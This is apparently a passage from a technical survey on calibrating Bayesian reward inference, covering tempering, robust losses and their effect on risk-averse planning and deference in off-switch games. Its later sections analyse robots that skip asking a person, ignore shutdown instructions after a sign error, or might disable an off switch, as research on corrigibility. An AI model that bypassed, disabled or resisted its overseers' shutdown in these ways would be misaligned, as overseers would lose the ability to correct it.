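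Cooling can also compensate for the error in a variational approximation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that an independent approximation can make predictions too uncertain, and that a suitable temperature below 1 restores the exact posterior's predictions. In the earlier example of two correlated rewards, cooling the independent approximation to T = 0.53 cuts the variance of their difference from 0.38 to the correct 0.2. It also cuts the variance of their sum from 0.38 to 0.2, although the correct value is 3.8, and coverage of 90% intervals for the sum falls from 40% to 29%. Predictions of choices between A and B depend only on the difference, so a designer who tuned the temperature on held-out comparisons would see the improvement but not the worse estimate of the sum.

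The same conflict appears when the goal is to earn reward instead of predict labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures for agents that learn to play simplified Atari games with Bayesian neural networks. Colder agents scored higher, although the paper describes cooling as deliberately underestimating uncertainty. A high score can therefore justify a temperature for playing the game, but it doesn't show that the agent's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

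### Calibrating to the wrong reward

Even a procedure that aims at coverage can calibrate the posterior to the wrong reward. The true value is unknown, so in step 4 GPC checks whether the intervals contain the best-fitting value for the original data. Bootstrap matching and Tanaka's method likewise measure how much the estimate varies around the best-fitting value. If the human model is wrong, that value is wrong too, and all three methods calibrate the posterior to it.

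When the judge favours long answers, GPC leaves η at about 1 with 100 independent answers, because every resample reproduces the judge's bias. The intervals then cover the inflated gap correctly but miss the true quality gap as often as they did without calibration.

Wu and Martin found the same pattern when they estimated the medical threshold with a logistic regression whose curve had the wrong shape. In the most severe version, coverage of the true threshold under GPC fell from 74% with 100 patients to 24% with 400. The other procedures did about as badly. With 400 patients, the typical error was 0.50, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 on either side of the estimate. A much lower η would have widened them enough, but nothing in the data showed that they were too narrow.

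### Tasks with a known reward

Evidence about this kind of error has to come from cases where the answer is known. Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, use such cases to choose η when estimating the effects of policies, such as a tobacco control programme in California. They hide some outcomes from places that the policy never reached, where its effect must be zero, and have the model estimate the effect there. They then choose the η with the lowest average score. The score adds the squared error of the estimate, the width of the interval, and a penalty if the interval misses the true value. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which it misses.

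In the simulations, the chosen η was near 1 when the model was correct and fell as hidden influences on the outcome grew stronger. The estimates also moved towards the truth. Lowering η pulls an estimate towards the prior, so this improvement depends on the prior being on the same side of the original estimate as the truth.

Researchers could use a similar procedure for rewards by giving people tasks with an announced scoring rule, inferring the rule from their behaviour, and choosing the η at which 90% of the intervals contain the true value. Ghosal and colleagues already use known rewards in this way to estimate β. Unlike resampling, such tasks can reveal errors in the model of human behaviour.

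Suppose the bias in the inferred gap varies across tasks, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.386. With 100 comparisons per task, the typical total error is √(0.25² + 0.386²) = 0.46, so η should be 0.30. With 10,000 comparisons, η should be 0.004. Keeping it at 0.30 would give 90% intervals that contain the true gap only about 16% of the time. An η calibrated on short tasks would therefore not carry over to a large dataset. The α in Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior would carry over, because a value of about 42 gives the right η at both sizes. If the bias were the same in every task, the designer could subtract it.

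Estimating the variance accurately requires many tasks. If the errors are normally distributed, an estimate from m tasks has a relative error of about √(2/m). That is 71% for four known rewards, the number in Ghosal and colleagues' user study, and 14% for a hundred.

The researcher can announce the points but can't set the person's β, so the test would have to use ratios of gaps, or a β estimated from separate tasks. Mathematics problems with checkable answers provide even less information, because they show which answer is better but not by how much.

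The hardest requirement is that people make the same errors in the calibration tasks as when they express their own preferences. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead will probably do so under an announced rule too. But a rater who normally favours long answers may stop doing so when told that length earns no points. The rater would then seem more reliable in the tasks than in the real data, and the designer would set η too high for that data.

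## What can tempering not repair?

In large samples, tempering widens or narrows the posterior by the same factor in every direction and leaves its centre unchanged. Even a well-chosen η therefore can't correct a posterior that is centred on the wrong reward or has the wrong shape.

### The centre of the posterior

In the example with 80 wins out of 100, suppose B is really better than A by 0.5, and the judge chose A so often only because it was longer. The estimated gap of 1.386 is then 1.886 above the true gap of −0.5. That distance is 7.5 posterior standard deviations at η = 1 and 3.8 at η = 0.25. With a flat prior, η would have to fall to about 0.03, so that the 100 answers counted as 3, for the 90% interval to reach −0.5. Even then, the posterior would give a 90% probability that A is better.

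Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, prove a general version of this. For any fixed η, as the number of observations n grows,

√n × (mean of the tempered posterior − maximum-likelihood estimate) → 0.

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value at which the likelihood peaks. It varies between datasets by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the effect of tempering on the mean eventually becomes negligible next to ordinary chance. The theorem has four conditions:

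- The likelihood has a single highest point, which approaches the best-fitting parameter value as data accumulate, with approximately normal errors.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around that value.
- Close to that value, the log-likelihood is approximately a parabola.
- The tails of the tempered posterior are thin enough for its mean and slightly higher moments to stay finite on the √n scale.

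The theorem allows the model to be wrong and the observations to be dependent, but it assumes a fixed number of parameters, so it doesn't directly cover a neural reward model with billions of weights.

The first condition also fails when several reward functions predict identical behaviour. Tempering can't help there either, because raising equal likelihoods to the same power leaves them equal.

*On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2021) works through a regression that has the same problem as the judge who favours length. It omits a variable that affects the outcome, so its best-fitting coefficient is the true coefficient plus a bias. The bias is the effect of the omitted variable times the average rise in that variable for each unit increase in the included one. For example, suppose a judge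 adds 0.5 to a rating for every extra hundred words, and answers with one more cited source are on average 60 words longer. A regression that ignores length overstates the value of a source by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, whatever the value of η.

Tempering can move the posterior mean if η falls as data accumulate. In 2026, Ray and colleagues showed that the mean stays equivalent to the maximum-likelihood estimate only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If η shrinks as fast as 1/n, the influence of the prior never fades. This happens with Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior, because it caps the effective number of answers in the data.

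For example, with a normal prior on the gap (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and an 80% share of wins, a fixed η of 0.25 puts the peak of the posterior at 1.13 after 100 comparisons and 1.38 after 10,000. Coarsening at α = 33 puts it at 1.12 and 1.18. Both methods pull the estimate towards the prior, regardless of the true gap. This reduces the error if the true gap is −0.5, although no η could bring the estimate below zero. It increases the error if the true gap is 2.

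### The shape of the posterior

Suppose a clerk records each of a person's 25 judgements about A and B four times, but records each of their 100 judgements about C and D once. The person prefers the first option 80% of the time in both sets. Estimating the reward gap between A and B requires η = 0.25 to correct for the duplicates, while estimating the gap between C and D requires η = 1, so no single η is right for both.

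| η for the whole dataset | Coverage of "90%" intervals, A–B gap | Coverage of "90%" intervals, C–D gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 99.9% |

Lowering η to 0.25 corrects the first gap, but it also discards three quarters of the good information about the second.

A matrix correction can fix both intervals. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* extends a method that Shaby introduced in 2014, called the open-faced sandwich. It works as follows:

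1. Draw reward functions from the posterior at any fixed η.
2. Subtract the centre of the posterior from each one.
3. Multiply what remains by the matrix V^½(ηH)^½, where V is the sandwich covariance and H is the curvature.
4. Add the centre back.

In the clerk's data at η = 1, the matrix doubles the deviations in the A–B gap and leaves those in the C–D gap unchanged. At η = 0.25, it leaves the A–B deviations unchanged and halves the C–D deviations. The resulting distribution is the same in both cases.

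Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, criticise a related correction by Müller, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve with the sandwich covariance. A bell curve fits badly if the sample is small or the posterior has several peaks, and it can produce values outside the permitted range. Stretching the samples keeps more of the original shape but can also push a reward past a limit set by the prior.

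Their alternative builds the calibration into the posterior. They replace the negative log-likelihood with the loss

½ n m(R)ᵀ W(R)⁻¹ m(R) + ½ ln |W(R)|,

where m(R) is the average slope of the original loss at reward function R, and W(R) is the variance of the slopes from individual observations. At the best-fitting reward the average slope is zero. Elsewhere, the loss depends on how large the slope is compared with its chance variation. If the observations vary more than the model expects, W is larger and the posterior is wider, so nobody has to tune η.

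They tested this on a linear regression with 100 observations that wrongly assumed constant noise. For the two coefficients affected, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 87% of the time under ordinary Bayes, 91% and 93% under Müller's correction, and 96% and 97% under the new method.

However, the method may be awkward for comparisons. As the reward gap grows, the predicted share of wins approaches 100%, so the average slope and the loss both level off. With 20 wins for A in 25 judgements, the density at very large gaps stays at about 4% of its peak. A flat prior would therefore give no proper posterior, and a very wide prior would leave a lot of probability on implausibly large gaps.

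These corrections, like the procedures for choosing η, require knowing which records belong together. Both also calibrate the intervals to the best-fitting wrong reward, so neither would show that B is better than A.

### Tempering an independent approximation

Tempering can also seem to correct a variational approximation that is too narrow. If two rewards each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an approximation that treats them as independent gives each a variance of only 0.19. Avella Medina and colleagues prove that, in large samples, tempering the posterior before fitting the approximation divides its variances by η. With a flat prior, η = 0.19 therefore restores both variances to 1. Their formula for the best η also gives 0.19 in this example if the human model is correct.

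| Quantity | Exact variance | Independent approximation, η = 1 | Independent approximation, η = 0.19 | Coverage of "90%" intervals at η = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(A) or r(B) alone | 1 | 0.19 | 1 | 90% |
| r(A) + r(B) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 | 77% |
| r(A) − r(B) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 | Over 99.9% |

Tempering improves the intervals for the sum, which had only 40% coverage at η = 1, but makes the intervals for the difference worse. The standard deviation of the difference was 1.4 times too large before tempering and is now 3.2 times too large. No η can correct both, because the approximation has no correlation between the rewards and rescaling it doesn't create one.

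A designer could easily miss this because, in simulations with known rewards, the intervals for individual rewards would have exactly the right coverage. Even if the designer tested the sum and the difference and pooled the results, the average coverage would be 88%, because the interval that is too wide offsets the one that is too narrow.

The η that corrects the individual variances also depends on details that have nothing to do with the person. If a third reward were uncorrelated with the first two, its variance would be correct at η = 1, and tempering with 0.19 would inflate it from 1 to 5.3. The η needed also depends on the prior. Suppose the data are comparisons between A and B, and each reward has a prior variance of 1.9. Tempering weakens only the data, so η = 0.19 raises the individual variances to just 0.70, and restoring them to 1 requires η = 0.10. *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp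 as Your ELBO* (2026) also concludes that the best temperature depends on how closely the approximating family can match the true posterior. An η tuned for one approximation may therefore be wrong for a better one.

*Variational bagging* (2025) recovers the missing correlations by fitting the approximation to many resampled datasets and combining the results. Each approximation treats the rewards as independent, but the rewards' centres move together from one resample to the next. In the two-reward example with a correct human model, the combined distribution would have a variance of about 4.2 for the sum, which is about 10% too large, and 0.6 for the difference, which is almost three times the correct value. Both are too large because they include each approximation's own width as well as the movement of the centres. A simple adjustment removes the excess, but the method requires a new fit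 for every resample.

### Robust losses

*Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) separates three problems that tempering uses one number to address. It handles a wrong likelihood by changing the loss, an unreliable prior by changing the penalty for departing from it, and limited computing power by choosing the approximating family. When the human model is wrong, the choice of loss matters most because it can change which reward the posterior concentrates on.

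The ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A few surprising observations can therefore dominate the estimate. Jewson reviews losses that limit their influence, including one based on the β-divergence (unrelated to the rationality coefficient β). With its parameter written as b, the loss for one answer is

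−p(answer)ᵇ / b + Σ p(option)¹⁺ᵇ / (1 + b).

The first term multiplies the answer's usual influence on the estimate by p(answer)ᵇ. At b = 0.5, an answer with a predicted probability of 1% has a tenth of its usual influence. The second term ensures that minimizing the loss still recovers the true parameter if the model is correct.

Frazier and colleagues tested a different robust loss on 100 numerical observations, 90% of them from a bell curve centred at the true value of −1 and the rest from one centred at 5. The ordinary posterior mean was 0.61 too high on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 2% of the time. The robust loss cut the bias to 0.10 and raised coverage to 83%, and Frazier and colleagues' own calibration raised coverage further to 94%. Tempering the ordinary posterior would have helped much less, because at η = 0.25 its 95% interval would extend about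 0.4 on either side of an estimate that was still about 0.6 too high.

Robust losses worked well there because the bad observations were rare and far from the others. The errors caused by a judge's preference for length are neither rare nor far from the other observations. With a single pair of options, the β-divergence loss and the ordinary loss are both lowest where the predicted share of wins equals the observed 80%, so both give a gap of 1.386. An answer can look surprising only if answers about other pairs make it improbable.

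Even then, the benefit may be small. For the person who prefers A to B to C but presses the wrong button 20% of the time, the ordinary loss gives a reward gap of 0.97 between neighbouring options, and the β-divergence loss with b = 1 gives 1.11. Both still predict the wrong share of wins for every pair.

Robust losses also have drawbacks. In the experiment by Frazier and colleagues, the posterior variance was 40% larger under the robust loss than under the ordinary one when there were no bad observations. The designer must choose b as well as η, and in 2025 Lee and colleagues knew of no method that estimated the two together. The designer still has to calibrate η because a general loss has no fixed scale.

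### Richer human models

A designer who suspects a preference for length can include it in the human model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + c))),

where d is the gap in quality and c is the bonus for A's extra length. The 80 wins determine only the sum, d + c = 1.386. If the prior for c has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of d is √(0.25² + 1²) = 1.03. The true gap of −0.5 is then 1.8 standard deviations from the estimate, compared with 3.8 after tempering with η = 0.25. The extra uncertainty affects only comparisons between answers of different lengths, so the system loses nothing when it compares answers of equal length.

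Unlike tempering, this model also shows what data would help. The designer could give the judge 100 pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other, with the same length difference as A and B. If the judge chose the longer version 87 times, c would be 1.90 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Combining this with the original comparisons gives d = −0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.39, which is close to the truth. The calculation assumes that padding doesn't change the quality of an answer and that the judge gives all pairs the same bonus for length.

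Jewson warns that richer models can become hard to interpret or require a lot of computation, and that even very complex models may be misspecified. But Chan, Critch and Dragan found that even a rough model of a bias can help a lot.

### Several human models at once

If a designer can't decide between human models, the system can keep more than one. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to a judge with no preference for length and a judge who adds 1.886 to A's score. Both models fit the 80 wins equally well, so with a wide prior on the gap they keep roughly equal weights. The posterior has one peak at 1.386 and another at −0.5, and the probability that A is better is about 51%. This describes the evidence much better than a single wide peak around 1.386.

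This protection can disappear if the models make different predictions, because small differences in fit add up until one model has nearly all the weight. That model may still be wrong about the reward, which would make the posterior overconfident again. Tempering the weights would slow their concentration on one model but not stop it.

A sensitivity analysis does not use the weights. The designer runs each human model separately and checks whether the conclusions agree. Jewson notes that parameters may mean different things in different models. For example, halving the rationality coefficient doubles the inferred rewards, so a designer should compare predictions or recommended actions instead of rewards. If the models recommend different actions, the designer knows that the choice of human model matters, but not which model is right.

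### Tempering as a hedge

The main argument for tempering is that it needs only one extra number, η, and no theory of what is wrong with the human model. Avella Medina and colleagues assume a small probability that the model is wrong, and measure the benefit of tempering by the expected divergence between the posterior a correct model would give and the one the system reports. This divergence grows in proportion to the squared error in the best-fitting reward if the posterior is not tempered, but only logarithmically if it is tempered with the best η.

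Suppose there is a 10% chance that the judge has the large preference for length in the example. With 100 comparisons, their formula gives a best η of 0.15, which reduces the expected divergence from 2.8 under the ordinary posterior to 0.95. If the bias were twice as large, the best η would be 0.04, and the expected divergence would fall from 11.4 to 1.6. Tempering can therefore greatly reduce the expected damage from an unlikely but large error.

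In the same example, the human model is right in 90% of cases. In those cases, η = 0.15 makes 100 good answers count as 15, so the intervals are 2.6 times as wide as they should be. In the other 10%, the true gap is still 2.9 standard deviations from the estimate, even with tempering.

Finding the best η also requires knowing how likely the model is to be wrong and how large the resulting error would be. Avella Medina and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably estimate the true parameter from data that the model misdescribes, so they leave the practical choice of η open. A designer who knows the likely size of a specific bias, such as a preference for length, can build it into the human model instead, without down-weighting the answers that the bias doesn't affect. Tempering makes more sense as protection against errors that the designer can't identify.

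## Does a wrong spread change when an AI takes risks or defers to a person?

Tempering discards information, so it is worth doing only if the wider posterior leads to better decisions. Ramachandran and Amir showed that an agent that only maximises its expected return, and can't learn more about the reward, should optimise the posterior mean reward. The posterior's width alone therefore makes no difference to what that agent should do.

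### Expected return depends only on the mean

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy π. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. This number depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function R. The return is

J(π, R) = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Averaging over the posterior gives

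E[J(π, R)] = Σ d(s, a) E[R(s, a)] = J(π, mean reward).

Every policy therefore has the same expected return under the whole posterior as under its mean, so the same policy is best in both cases. For example, a route that visits A twice and B once has a return of 2r(A) + r(B), ignoring discounting. If the mean rewards of A and B are 1 and 3, the expected return is 5, whatever the standard deviations of the two rewards and the correlation between them.

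The proof fails if the person can influence the agent along the way. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the result assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward function, and that an off switch breaks this assumption. If the person stops bad actions, the number of times the agent takes an action depends on R. The expected contribution of that action is then

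E[dR] = E[d] E[R] + Cov(d, R).

The covariance is positive if the person allows good actions more often than bad ones. It is zero if the agent is certain of the reward, so the spread now affects what the agent should do.

An approximation can also change decisions by moving the mean. AVRIL does this, and so does tempering when the prior is informative and data are scarce.

### Planning for the worst 10% of cases

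A risk-averse agent uses the spread even if it can't learn anything more. It might choose the policy with the highest CVaR, the average return in the worst 10% of cases. It can estimate this by averaging the lowest tenth of a policy's returns under the sampled reward functions.

If returns are normally distributed, as before, this average is 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose a safe route has a mean return of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a risky route has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Their CVaRs are 3.25 and 2.5, so the agent takes the safe route. If an approximation halves both standard deviations, the CVaRs become 4.12 and 4.25, and the agent takes the risky route.

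The standard deviation of a route's return depends on the correlations between rewards. In the earlier example, the sum r(A) + r(B) had a variance of 3.8, but the independent approximation gave 0.38. The CVaR of a route through both A and B should therefore be 3.4 below the mean, but under the approximation it is only 1.1 below.

CVaR can also respond to uncertainty that has no bearing on the choice. Suppose the two routes are equally long, so an unknown constant in the reward adds the same amount to both returns, and that amount has a standard deviation of 3. The total standard deviations are then 3.16 and 3.61, and the CVaRs are −0.55 and −0.33. The agent now prefers the risky route, although the constant can't make either route better than the other. Comparing each route with the best one under the same reward function avoids this, because the constant cancels.

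### Risk-averse policies on the 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested both kinds of planning on the 100 random grids they used to check coverage. For each method, they computed one policy that maximised the mean return and another that maximised the 10% CVaR. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last two columns show how every policy scores under ValueWalk's samples, which closely approximate the exact posterior. These scores can exceed 100 because other plausible reward functions may offer higher returns than the true one.

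| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean return over the posterior | Worst-10% return over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
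| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

The best policy for the true reward does badly under the posterior because it crosses squares that no demonstration covered. No one could tell from the demonstrations alone that those squares were safe.

CVaR planning raised ValueWalk's worst-10% score by only 2.2 points, less than the standard error of either score. This may be because unvisited squares had a prior mean of −1, so maximising the mean already favoured avoiding them to some extent.

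The benefit appears larger in the standard errors. Multiplying them by √100 gives the standard deviation of the true return across grids, which was about 18 points for ValueWalk's mean policy and 13 for its CVaR policy. So risk-averse planning made ValueWalk's returns more consistent without lowering their average. For QVIRL, the standard deviation fell only from 21 to 19, while the average return fell by almost 4 points.

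Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. Its CVaR policy was 12.4 points behind ValueWalk's on the worst-10% score. But its mean policy, which doesn't use the spread, was already 10.9 points behind on the same score, so errors in the mean could account for most of the gap.

AVRIL's failure can't be due to its narrow spread alone. If its standard deviations had been the only error, its mean policy would have been the same as ValueWalk's and scored 75.4. Instead it did worse than moving at random, so the mean rewards must have been badly wrong too. CVaR planning helped AVRIL a lot, and even raised its mean return over the posterior from 5.4 to 27.1. Caution apparently made up for some of the error in the means, but the resulting policy still earned less than half of ValueWalk's true return.

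### The off-switch game

An agent that only maximises expected return may still have a reason to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility and has three options:

- Act at once, which gives the person U.
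- Switch itself off, which gives the person 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without waiting, the best the robot can expect is max(μ, 0), where μ is the mean of its distribution. The gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(μ, 0).

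This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the distribution gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Even a very overconfident robot should therefore wait if asking doesn't reduce the reward and the person never makes a mistake. The size of the spread matters once asking reduces the reward or the person sometimes makes mistakes.

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is

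σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the probability below a given point. Suppose μ = 1 and asking costs 0.02, perhaps because it takes up the person's time. With σ = 1 the gain is 0.083, so the robot should ask. With σ = 0.5 the gain is 0.004, so it should act at once.

If σ should be 1 but an approximation gives 0.5, the robot doesn't ask and forgoes 0.083 − 0.02 = 0.063 per decision on average. Individual losses can be much larger, since the action has a 16% chance of being harmful, with a mean harm of 0.53 in those cases. In the opposite case, where σ should be 0.5 but the robot uses 1, it asks unnecessarily and loses only 0.016.

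Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a version where the robot gets a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The average value to the customer was highest when the robot's standard deviation matched that of the exact posterior. Widening the distribution further made the robot more inclined to wait but less useful, and the loss grew faster when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that overconfidence makes an agent hard to correct, while too little confidence makes it ineffective.

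### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), the Boltzmann rule for a choice between U and 0. Here β is the rationality coefficient, but their paper uses β for its inverse, so a larger value there means more mistakes. The next table gives illustrative calculations of the gain from waiting, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

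| Robot's distribution for U | Person never errs | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.083 | 0.068 | −0.125 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.010 | −0.231 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.0004 | −0.0003 | −0.148 |

At β = 5, halving the standard deviation makes the robot bypass the person, even if asking carries no penalty. At β = 1, the robot should bypass the person in all three cases, because the person would block too many good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

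They prove that, for a normal distribution, the gain equals

σ² × (average slope of the person's policy) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot).

The slope is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. The first term is the covariance between the person's decision and the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. With μ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 1, the average slope is 0.178 and the person overrules the robot 30.3% of the time, so the gain is 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125.

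Tempering and lowering β also affect deference differently. For a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and β = 5, tempering with η = 0.25 raises the gain from waiting from −0.010 to 0.068, so the robot waits. Under a flat prior, halving β only doubles the scale of the rewards, so the gain doubles to −0.020 and the robot still acts without asking.

These calculations depend heavily on the assumed β, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that behaviour can't reveal both β and the rewards unless the designer adds normative assumptions. The way researchers collect preferences can also make people look less reliable than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that someone who must choose between options they can't compare may give a different answer the next time. A robot that interprets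 the change as error will have less reason to defer to that person.

### Rare but serious losses

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the normal distribution and the Boltzmann rule. In its version, the robot compares the expected harm that the person would prevent with the expected benefit that the person would mistakenly block. The standard deviation doesn't appear in this comparison, which depends on how likely good and bad outcomes are, how large they are on average, and how often the person judges each kind correctly.

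Suppose a robot's action has a 95% chance of being worth 1 and a 5% chance of being worth −10, and the person overseeing it makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Waiting for the person's decision prevents an expected harm of 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45 and blocks an expected benefit of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so the robot should wait. If an approximation shrinks the 5% to 0.5%, waiting prevents an expected harm of only 0.045 and blocks an expected benefit of about 0.1, so the robot acts without waiting. A variational method that fits one peak of the posterior and misses a small, distant one could cause this error. Multiplying the standard deviation of the fitted peak by a constant wouldn't necessarily restore the missing 5%.

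### Learning the preferences first

In the original game, the robot's distribution is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns its distribution from the person's choices. The person first sends a message of pairwise preferences, for instance between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the message to compute a posterior over the person's utility function, then decides whether to try a new recipe, stay with the old one, or ask.

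If a person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of their preferences should provably never defer to them. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference, though it may not be sufficient. If messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences has no reason to defer even if the person is perfectly rational.

They also tested how the approximation of the posterior affects the decision. In 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 noisy preferences and used one of four methods:

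- A single best estimate, with no uncertainty.
- The Laplace approximation.
- Expectation propagation, which fits a bell curve by matching means and covariances.
- Sampling from the exact, skewed form of the posterior.

The robot with a single best estimate never deferred. The other three methods produced similar mixes of decisions, and sampling came closest to the optimum. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that approximate Bayesian inference is better than ignoring uncertainty altogether.

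This suggests that small errors in the spread often don't change the decision. But the simulations used a correct human model, and none of the approximations was as badly overconfident as AVRIL. Individual decisions could also differ even when the overall shares are similar.

### When the distribution is in the wrong place

Widening the posterior may not help if its mean is far from the truth. Suppose the robot's posterior for an action's value has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is −2. The robot expects to gain about 0.0004 by deferring to a perfectly rational person, far less than the 0.02 it loses by asking. Increasing the standard deviation by half raises the expected gain to only 0.013, so the robot still acts without asking, and the person loses 2. The standard deviation would have to rise to about 1.6 for asking to be worthwhile. In a large sample, that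 requires an η of about 0.38.

Some errors make an AI prefer a risky plan however uncertain it is about the unknown parameter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot doesn't know whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1. The risky plan's true value is 2 − 52θ, so the robot gains 2 if θ = 0 and loses 50 if θ = 1. A safe plan is worth 1. But because of a programmer's sign error, the robot calculates the risky plan's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both more than the safe plan's 1, so the robot prefers the risky plan under every posterior over θ.

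A shutdown instruction from the person doesn't stop the robot. Even if the robot treats the instruction as evidence about θ, it still expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. Carey gives the sign error a 10% probability, and θ is 1 half the time, so the worst outcome occurs in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. In one version of the example, the robot is hard-coded to obey shutdown instructions, so the person can get an expected value of 0.9 by asking for the safe option and shutting the robot down if it does anything else. This fails if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the shutdown switch doesn't work.

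Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn more about U only from the person's decision. If it could learn the same thing another way, it might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

An agent can defer for reasons other than uncertainty about rewards. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses between acting autonomously and asking for oversight, and it learns when to ask from the rewards it receives. Its incentive to ask doesn't depend on the spread of a reward posterior, so correcting the spread wouldn't strengthen that incentive.

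### Bounds on the probability of harm

A designer could also use the posterior to block any action that is too likely to cause harm. Suppose an action counts as harmful if its value to the person is below −1, and the system blocks any action with a harm probability above 1%. If the posterior over an action's value is normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimated probability of harm is 2.3%, so the system blocks the action. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 lowers that estimate by a factor of about 700, to 0.003%, so the system allows the action.

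Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a more cautious estimate than this kind of average. They consider a set of theories about how the data arise, each of which gives its own probability that an action is harmful. In reward inference, a theory could combine a reward function with a human model. Their strongest bound for data that aren't independent works as follows:

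1. Rank the theories from the most to the least probable under the posterior.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest harm probability given by any theory in this set.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set however much data arrives. As long as it does, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability.

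The proof requires the exact posterior. In the next table, the three theories have equal prior probabilities. The last column shows what happens if a clerk enters every observation twice, which squares the likelihoods.

| | Probability of harm | Correct posterior | Posterior with every observation entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 99.2% |
| Theory 2 | 5% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Theory 3 | 60% | 2% | 0.05% |
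| Average harm probability | | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Cautious bound, α = 0.01 | | 60% | 0.1% |

The cautious bound falls from 60% to 0.1% because only the first theory remains in the set. Tempering with η = 0.5 would undo the double counting and return the other two theories to the set. The bound is more sensitive than the average because it depends on whether improbable theories narrowly pass or miss a cut-off.

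Approximate methods are least reliable for such theories. Even 50 independent samples from the correct posterior would have a 36% chance of missing the third theory. A variational method that concentrates on the first theory could miss the other two. Bengio and colleagues list how to estimate the posterior efficiently and how approximation errors affect the results among the open problems. They also note that finding the theories that belong in the set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

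One experiment tested the bounds in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The reward for each action depended on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. An episode lasted up to 25 steps but ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold.

With α near 1, the system rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a system using the average harm probability.

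To guarantee the bound with 90% probability in this game, α would have to be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001, and at values that small the system blocks nearly everything. The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment shows how much caution reduces performance when the model is right, but not what happens when the posterior is approximate or misspecified.

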